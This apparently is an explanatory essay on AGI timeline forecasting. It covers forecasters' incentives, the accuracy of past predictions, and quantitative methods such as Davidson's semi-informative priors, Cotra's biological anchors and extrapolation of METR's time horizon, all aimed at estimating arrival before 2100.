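Company heads have an incentive to predict early arrival, because such predictions attract investors, staff and customers. *Why smart people make weak arguments* doubts that they are lying and suggests that they have come to believe their own publicity. It adds that critics have incentives too. For example, a professor who has written a book against AI hype has a reputation to protect. These incentives do not show that a forecast is wrong, but they are reasons to give more weight to forecasters' arguments and less to their confidence.

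Forecasters also change their minds together. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* tracks a number of well-known forecasters and finds that they generally moved their predicted dates for AGI closer in 2023 and 2024 and pushed them back in 2025, when only one person's date came closer. Everyone who changed a date between January and April 2026 moved it closer again. The AI Futures Project followed part of this pattern. In February 2026 it judged that progress had run at about two-thirds of the speed in *AI 2027*, its detailed scenario in which AGI arrives in 2027. Observer reports that it then expected AGI between 2029 and 2032. By August its dates had become slightly earlier, according to its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

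Changing a forecast in response to evidence is sensible, but a good forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the direction of her next revision. If she expects next year's models to convince her that AGI is closer, she should predict an earlier date now. When many people move their dates in the same direction for a year and then all reverse, they are probably reacting to the latest releases more strongly than a forecast about decades justifies. They also read the same news, so agreement among a thousand respondents is much weaker evidence than agreement among a thousand people who formed their opinions independently.

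### How accurate past forecasts were

In the best-known study of past AI forecasts, *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. That range suits forecasters because it is near enough to interest people but far enough away that few will remember the prediction.

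Critics of expert surveys still cite the study for another claim. Breezy Scroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction*, for instance, mentions 2012 research in its report of the philosopher Émile Torres's objections, and says it found experts' long-range predictions no more accurate than the public's. If this means Armstrong and Sotala's paper, it overstates the result. They compared the dates that experts and non-experts gave, and most of those dates hadn't yet passed, so nobody could say which group was more accurate. The comparison also contained an error. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts found that they had misread a spreadsheet column as showing whether each person was an expert, when it recorded how the person had arrived at a prediction. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the mistake.

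The tendency to say "about twenty years" is separate from that error. It makes the latest AI Impacts result look less impressive, because 2042 was 18 years away when the researchers answered. But in 2016, researchers in the same series of surveys gave an answer of 45 years, which they would not have done if they always said twenty years out of habit.

Experts have expected too much of computers before. Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any human work by 1985, but they could not. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because neural networks would obviously outperform them within five years. Neural networks now read many kinds of scan very well, but hospitals still employ radiologists, who also decide which scans a patient needs and discuss doubtful cases with other doctors. Hinton was roughly right about how well neural networks would read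 scans, but his mistake about radiologists' jobs suggests that benchmark results are a poor basis for forecasting the end of a profession.

Experts and forecasters have also underestimated AI progress, especially in the last few years. In 2016, respondents to AI Impacts' survey expected machines to write a good high-school essay by 2026, but chatbots could do it by about the end of 2022. In 2022, superforecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave an AI system about a 2% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it about 9%. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached that standard in July 2025.

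Progress was also faster than the institute's 2026 panel expected, even before its survey closed. When the survey opened on 20 April, the highest time horizon METR had measured at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a model with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, so more than four-fifths of the expected increase had already happened. The experts gave even odds that the horizon would reach eight hours by 2030, and the superforecasters gave the same odds for 2028.

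The underestimates mostly concern tests with clear scores, and many of the overestimates concern whole jobs or work in the physical world. In the 2016 survey, for example, researchers expected machines to drive trucks better than people by 2027, but in late 2026 driverless trucks still run on only a limited number of routes. Today's benchmark results are therefore not a good reason to assume that forecasters are too cautious about jobs as well.

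The computer scientist Scott Aaronson used to dismiss Ray Kurzweil's forecast, extrapolated from the growth of computing power, that machines would reach human level in about 2029. Aaronson thought that more computing power wouldn't produce intelligence unless somebody first understood how intelligence worked. After language models improved so much with scale, he acknowledged that Kurzweil's crude method had done better than his own more sophisticated doubts. His mistake was reasonable, since nobody knew how intelligence worked, but engineers didn't need to know that to improve the models.

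### A date 74 years away

Very few AI forecasts have covered a period close to the 74 years between 2026 and 2100. In one of the longest, Alan Turing predicted in 1950 that in about fifty years an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of telling a computer from a person after five minutes of typed conversation. Careful experiments first showed language models doing this well in about 2024, roughly 24 years later than he predicted. His forecast was still remarkably good for a time when computers filled a room. But we remember it partly because it was good, and it concerned one test, not every office job.

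Simon's forecast suggests how a much larger error would change these dates. The machines he predicted by 1985 still don't exist in 2026, 41 years later. If current forecasts are also 41 years too early, the researchers' date for HLMI moves from 2042 to 2083, and the date at which the panel's overall chance reaches 50% moves from about 2057 to about 2098, both still before 2100. But errors may grow with the length of the forecast. Simon allowed twenty years from 1965, and more than three times as long has passed. If the panel's estimate is too short by a factor of three, the 31 years from 2026 to 2057 become 93, and its date moves to about 2119.

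The prediction would still hold if such a system arrived earlier than forecast, in 2035 for example, because it only requires arrival before 2100. If the most confident forecasts for 2026 and 2027 fail, that would be only weak evidence about 2100, because delays of a decade or two are common in this record and would still leave time to spare.

The median panellist gave a 20% chance that AGI will not be recognised before 2100, whether because the missing methods take a century to find, because governments forbid the search, or for some other reason. The record of missed deadlines can't show whether 20% is too high or too low, and nobody has been able to check a forecast like this.

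## How a probability of arrival before 2100 is calculated

We can check how a forecaster arrived at a probability for 2100. Some forecasters base it on the number of years in which AI research has failed to produce AGI. Others project the growth of computing power, extend the trend in METR's time horizon, or multiply the probabilities of all the steps required for AGI. Published results range from 5% to about 80%, and much of the difference comes from a few inputs that the forecasters chose by judgement.

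### Counting the years of failure

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop, and has heard little each year except that AGI still doesn't exist. Davidson asks how likely she should think it is that AGI will arrive in the years ahead.

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had a rule for estimating the chance that the next trial will succeed. It adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real trials, then takes the share of the total that are successes. If each year counts as one trial, the chance of success in the year after 70 years of failure is 1/72, or about 1.4%.

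This rule gives implausibly high probabilities at the start. In 1956 it would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Davidson compares this kind of reasoning to guessing that a month-old building will stand for about another month. We know that most buildings last much longer and that ambitious research rarely succeeds in its first year.

He therefore replaces Laplace's 1/2 with a chosen number p, the chance of success in the first year. After n years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is

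1 / (1/p + n)

(His full formula has n/v in place of n, where v controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. He mostly sets v to 1.) To find the chance that the next k years all fail, we multiply the chances of failure for each year. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves

(1/p + n − 1) / (1/p + n + k − 1)

Counting 2026 as a failure, there have been 70 years since 1956, and 73 remain from 2027 to 2099. If p is 1/300, the chance of no AGI before 2100 is

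369/370 × 370/371 × … × 441/442 = 369/442 ≈ 0.83

so the chance of arrival is about 17%. Other values of p give very different answers:

| Chance of success in the first year (p) | Chance of arrival from 2027 to 2099 |
|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 6% |
| 1/300 | 17% |
| 1/100 | 30% |
| 1/50 | 38% |
| 1/2 | 51% |

With p at 1/300, the seventy years of failure lower the yearly chance only to 1/370. A very low result from this formula comes mainly from assuming at the start that AGI would take centuries. The formula is unfair to optimists, because even a p close to 1 gives only about 51%.

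To choose p, Davidson looked at 11 ambitious scientific and technological projects, with a median completion time of 75 years. If AGI were typical of them, p would be about 1/76 and the chance of arrival before 2100 about 33%. He thinks AGI needs unusually many separate advances, so he prefers 1/300, with a plausible range from 1/1000 to 1/100. He calls all his arguments for these numbers fairly weak.

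Davidson also tries counting each 1% increase in the total work done by AI researchers, or in the computation used for the largest system, as a trial. Both were growing fast, so a decade contains many more trials than when each year is one. His central estimate for 2036 is 4% when he counts years, 8% when he counts increases in researchers' work, and 15% when he counts increases in computation. He combines these versions and gives some weight to AGI being impossible. Counting from the end of 2020, his central estimate for 2100 is 20%, with a low estimate of 5% and a high estimate of 35%.

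The main objection is that the calculation ignores how close researchers have come to building a computer that can do any white-collar job. It would give the same probability whether the best machine of 2026 could barely add or could write most of a company's software. Davidson lists this as a weakness of his method and presents the result as a starting point that should be adjusted for other evidence.

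A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an explanation of the method, calls the method "useless" because there was never a clear "first trial" that could have had a probability. Treating 1957 as a failed attempt at AGI is certainly odd. But Davidson also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order, and after a few decades these models gave yearly chances of AGI within a factor of two of the simple model's. The choice of p can change the answer by much more.

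### Comparing computing power with the brain

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote a draft report that used evidence about how AI systems improve to forecast "transformative" AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Such a system could probably do a great deal of office work, though not necessarily every white-collar job.

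Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains the method, which has three steps:

1. Estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020.
2. Estimate how much computation a project will be able to afford in each future year.
3. For each year, find the probability that the affordable amount is at least as large as the required amount.

Nobody knows how many arithmetic operations are required, so Cotra used the human brain as a guide. She made several estimates, known as biological anchors, and weighted each by how plausible she found it.

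| Anchor | Typical requirement (operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| What one brain computes from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| A brain-sized network, short feedback | 10³² | 15% |
| A network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| A brain-sized network, medium feedback | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| A brain-sized network, long feedback | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Everything that nervous systems have computed since the first neurons evolved | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
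| More than any of these | – | 10% |

"Feedback" here means how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the network better or worse. A second may be enough if the task is to predict the next word, but it may take years if the task is to run a company, and training needs a huge number of such trials. Cotra regarded this as the largest uncertainty in her model.

The affordable amount in year t is

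A(t) = money spent × operations per dollar × efficiency of the training method

Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years until it had fallen a millionfold. She expected efficiency to double every two to three years, and spending to double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP. With these assumptions, she calculated a chance of arrival of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100.

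A simplified calculation shows how the growth rate affects the date. If the required amount is R, the amount used today is A, and affordable computation grows by a factor g each year, the gap closes in

log(R/A) / log(g) years

GPT-3 took roughly 10²³ operations to train in 2020. The medium-feedback anchor is 3 × 10³⁴ operations, or 3 × 10¹¹ times as many. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reports that Cotra's assumptions implied that training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year, which would close the gap in about 21 years, by 2041. Measured growth was about 10.7-fold a year, which would close it in 11 years, by 2031.

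Most of the error was in efficiency. Cotra expected it to improve by about 30% a year, but the measured rate was about 200%. She had relied mainly on a study of how much computation it took to match a 2012 image-recognition system. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on harder tasks, where more of the easy gains remain. Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main input.

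By 2022 Cotra had moved her median date from about 2050 to about 2040. A 2023 version of the model by Davidson, which included AI speeding up AI research, gave 2043. Astral Codex Ten reports that the date became 2030 when John Crox put the measured growth rates into Davidson's version in 2025. These corrections change the probability of arrival before 2100 much less than they change the median date. Even in Cotra's original model, most of the anchors became affordable well before 2100, and faster growth doesn't remove the 10% she assigned to the possibility that they are all too low.

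A more basic objection is that enough computation may not produce the required abilities. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, explains that developers also need a way for the system to make a huge number of attempts at the task it is learning. This might be too difficult for a job like management, where one attempt can take years and affect real people. He also discusses the objection that AI systems only match patterns and don't truly understand. He replies that even if breakthroughs are needed, the model is too optimistic only if researchers can't achieve them within several decades.

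The model could also be too pessimistic, because researchers may find a much cheaper method than training one enormous network. Cotra thought it was probably too optimistic about the near future and too pessimistic about the distant future. Karnofsky agrees with most of the criticisms he has heard, but in Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* he defends the method as a way to set limits on the date. This defence is more useful for a forecast about 2100 than for one about 2035.

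### Extending the time horizon

Computing power is something that developers put into AI systems. We can also extrapolate from what the systems achieve, using METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate. If the horizon doubles every d months, the time until it reaches a target is

d × log₂(target / current horizon) months

A person works about 2,000 hours a year. In May 2026 METR put the best model's horizon at 16 hours or more for a 50% success rate. From 16 hours, the horizon would have to grow 125-fold to reach a working year, which is about seven doublings. At four months per doubling, that would take 28 months, until September 2028. Recent results are consistent with this pace. The horizon grew from GPT-5's 214 minutes in August 2025 to 16 hours in May 2026, a little over two doublings in nine months.

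But few employers would keep an accountant whose year's work had a 50% chance of being right. The horizon for an 80% success rate was 3.1 hours, and METR's curve implies about half an hour for 95%. If these horizons double just as quickly, the dates are only slightly later:

| Success rate | Horizon in May 2026 | Doublings to reach 2,000 hours | Date at 4 months each | Date at 12 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
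| 50% | 16 hours | 7.0 | September 2028 | 2033 |
| 80% | 3.1 hours | 9.3 | mid-2029 | 2035 |
| 95% | about 0.5 hours | 12.0 | mid-2030 | 2038 |

For computers to miss the 2100 date, progress would have to slow to less than one doubling a decade at the 50% rate, or less than about one every six years at the 95% rate. The prediction would therefore be wrong only if the trend nearly stopped, or if the horizon were a poor measure of the ability to do a job.

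Task length may well be a poor measure, since it didn't predict agents' success on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. A system might complete a year-long programming project and still fail to detect that a supplier has stopped replying.

A working year is also an arbitrary target. Astral Codex Ten argues that most human projects either take less than a year or can be split into parts that do. But a manager's work might depend on having spent ten years at the same firm. Because the growth is exponential, raising the target to ten years adds only 3.3 doublings, which take about 13 months. This assumes that knowing a firm for ten years is like doing a very long task.

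The 16-hour figure is uncertain, but if the true horizon were half as long, the date would be only one doubling time later. A bigger problem is that it's hard to check whether the trend continues, because to time people on 2,000-hour tasks, METR would have to pay each of them for a year of work.

The trend also depends on growth that can't last forever. Of the 10.7-fold yearly increase in effective computation, a factor of about 3.6 came from using more computation and a factor of about 3.0 from better methods. If shortages of chips or electricity stopped the growth in computation, only the gains from better methods would remain. Assuming that the horizon grows in step with effective computation, it would double about every nine months instead of every four, and reach a working year in about five years. Progress in methods might slow as well, because researchers need computing power for their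 experiments. Money is also limited. If the cost of the largest training run is $1 billion and doubles every year, it will pass $300 billion, roughly 1% of America's GDP, in a little over eight years.

Governments or companies could also slow progress deliberately. Cotra's report didn't model outside events that might halt AI research. In the comments on Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), one reader argues that this could be one of the most important factors, because chip factories cost billions and are easy for governments to control, and states already restrict nuclear power and human cloning. Another reader doubts that governments will act before AGI exists. A 20-year delay, the first reader's example, would make most forecasts for the 2030s wrong but still leave time before 2100. A ban would have to last for most of the century to prevent arrival by then.

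To turn an extrapolated date into a probability, a forecaster has to judge how likely the trend is to continue and how likely a system with such a long horizon is to be able to do any white-collar job. If she gives the first an 80% chance, and the second a 60% chance if the trend continues, multiplying the two gives 48%.

### Multiplying the conditions

That calculation multiplies the chances of two conditions. Some writers apply the same method to a longer list. The correct formula for three conditions is

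P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

In 2023 Open Philanthropy held an essay contest whose questions included how likely AGI was by 2043. In their entry, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders multiplied the probabilities of ten conditions and got 0.4%. They gave a 60% chance that researchers would find the necessary algorithms, a 40% chance that AI systems could learn faster than people, and a 16% chance that running them would become cheap enough. Other conditions included good robots and no major war. White-collar work doesn't need robots, and the prediction in this report has no limit on cost, so those two conditions don't apply here.

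The method makes people spell out their assumptions and notice obstacles they might have forgotten. But it can also make the result far too low if they estimate each condition as though the others were unrelated. Suppose there are five conditions, each with a 70% chance. If they are independent, the chance that all five hold is

0.7⁵ ≈ 17%

Now suppose they all depend on whether present methods are basically sound. There is a 60% chance that they are, in which case each condition has a 95% chance of being met. Otherwise, each has only a 32.5% chance. Every condition still has a 70% chance overall, but the chance that all five hold is

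0.6 × 0.95⁵ + 0.4 × 0.325⁵ ≈ 47%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders meant each of their figures to assume that the earlier conditions had been met, which is the right method. This is difficult in practice, because a forecaster who thinks AI probably won't learn faster than people has to imagine a world in which it does, then estimate how much AI would cost to run in that world.

The word "any" in the prediction creates the same problem. If there were 100 white-collar occupations and a machine had an independent 99% chance of being able to do each one, its chance of being able to do all of them would be only 37%. But a machine that could do 99 of them could very probably do the last one too, unless that occupation required something unusual.

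Davidson tried a version of his model in which AGI requires several independent achievements, though he calls the independence assumption "fairly unrealistic". He held the chance of success in the first 100 years fixed so that adding requirements didn't make AGI harder overall. With p at 1/300 for the simple model, the chance by 2036 rose from 4.2% with one requirement to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred, because the added requirements made success less likely in the early years and more likely later. So a forecaster who has already allowed for AGI being difficult has no reason to lower her estimate again just because she divides it into more parts.

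A list of conditions usually describes only one route to AGI, so multiplying them leaves out the others. If there were three independent routes, each with a 17% chance, the chance that at least one would succeed is

1 − (1 − 0.17)³ ≈ 43%

Real routes aren't fully independent, since a ban on large data centres could block several at once. But the chance that at least one succeeds can't be lower than the chance that the most promising one does. According to Astral Codex Ten, the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky used this kind of reasoning against Cotra's original dates, arguing that if current methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find a better one before then.

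A later deadline also raises the probability. If five independent conditions each have a 70% chance of being met by 2043 and a 95% chance by 2100, the chance that all five are met rises from 17% to 77%. A very low estimate for 2043 is therefore compatible with a high one for 2100, as long as the obstacles can be overcome with more time.

### Combining the methods

In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, considered several of these estimates together. In Cold Takes' *"Most Important Century" Series*, he gave transformative AI a chance of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He meant systems that could automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology, so his target overlaps with the prediction about jobs but is not the same.

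Cotra's model was the main factor in his forecast. He didn't calculate the two-thirds with a formula, but a simple average shows what it implies. If we combine only Cotra's figure, which he rounds to 80%, and Davidson's 20%, we need to give Cotra's about 78% of the weight to get the same answer:

0.78 × 80% + 0.22 × 20% ≈ 67%

With equal weights, the result would be 50%. The choice of weights depends on whether we trust a detailed model with many uncertain inputs more than a crude one that leaves out most of the evidence. Effective computation has since grown faster than Cotra's model predicted, which is a reason to raise the estimate, but this growth doesn't show that computation is enough.

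### How impossibility limits the result

All these methods depend on whether a digital computer can do the work at all. If q is the probability that it can't, the chance of arrival is

(1 − q) × the chance of arrival if it can

Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that such a machine is impossible can't consistently give the prediction more than a 70% chance, even if she is sure that a possible machine would arrive by 2030. For her, the 17% from counting failures becomes 0.7 × 17%, or about 12%. If she also thinks there is an independent 10% chance of a ban lasting until 2100, her limit falls to 0.7 × 0.9, or 63%.

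Only a belief like Penrose's, that no computer can do what the brain does, should affect q. Someone who thinks the missing ideas will take 200 years to find should lower only the second factor, so that the same doubt isn't counted twice.

Evidence can change q. In Davidson's model, each year of failure makes impossibility a little more likely, and the effect is strongest for people who expected success to be easy. Someone who thought in 1956 that AGI had a 20% chance of being impossible, and who set p at 1/300, would have raised that chance to only 23% by 2020. With p at 1/10, they would have raised it to 67%, because so many failures would be very surprising if AGI were possible and that easy.

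Partial successes can lower q in the same way. Suppose someone starts at 30% and thinks machines had a 60% chance of learning unfamiliar games by 2026 if AGI is possible, but only a 20% chance if it isn't. After seeing them do it, she should lower q to

(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 12.5%

and her limit rises to 87.5%. But someone who expected machines to master such games whether or not AGI was possible has no reason to change her estimate, and her limit stays at 70%.
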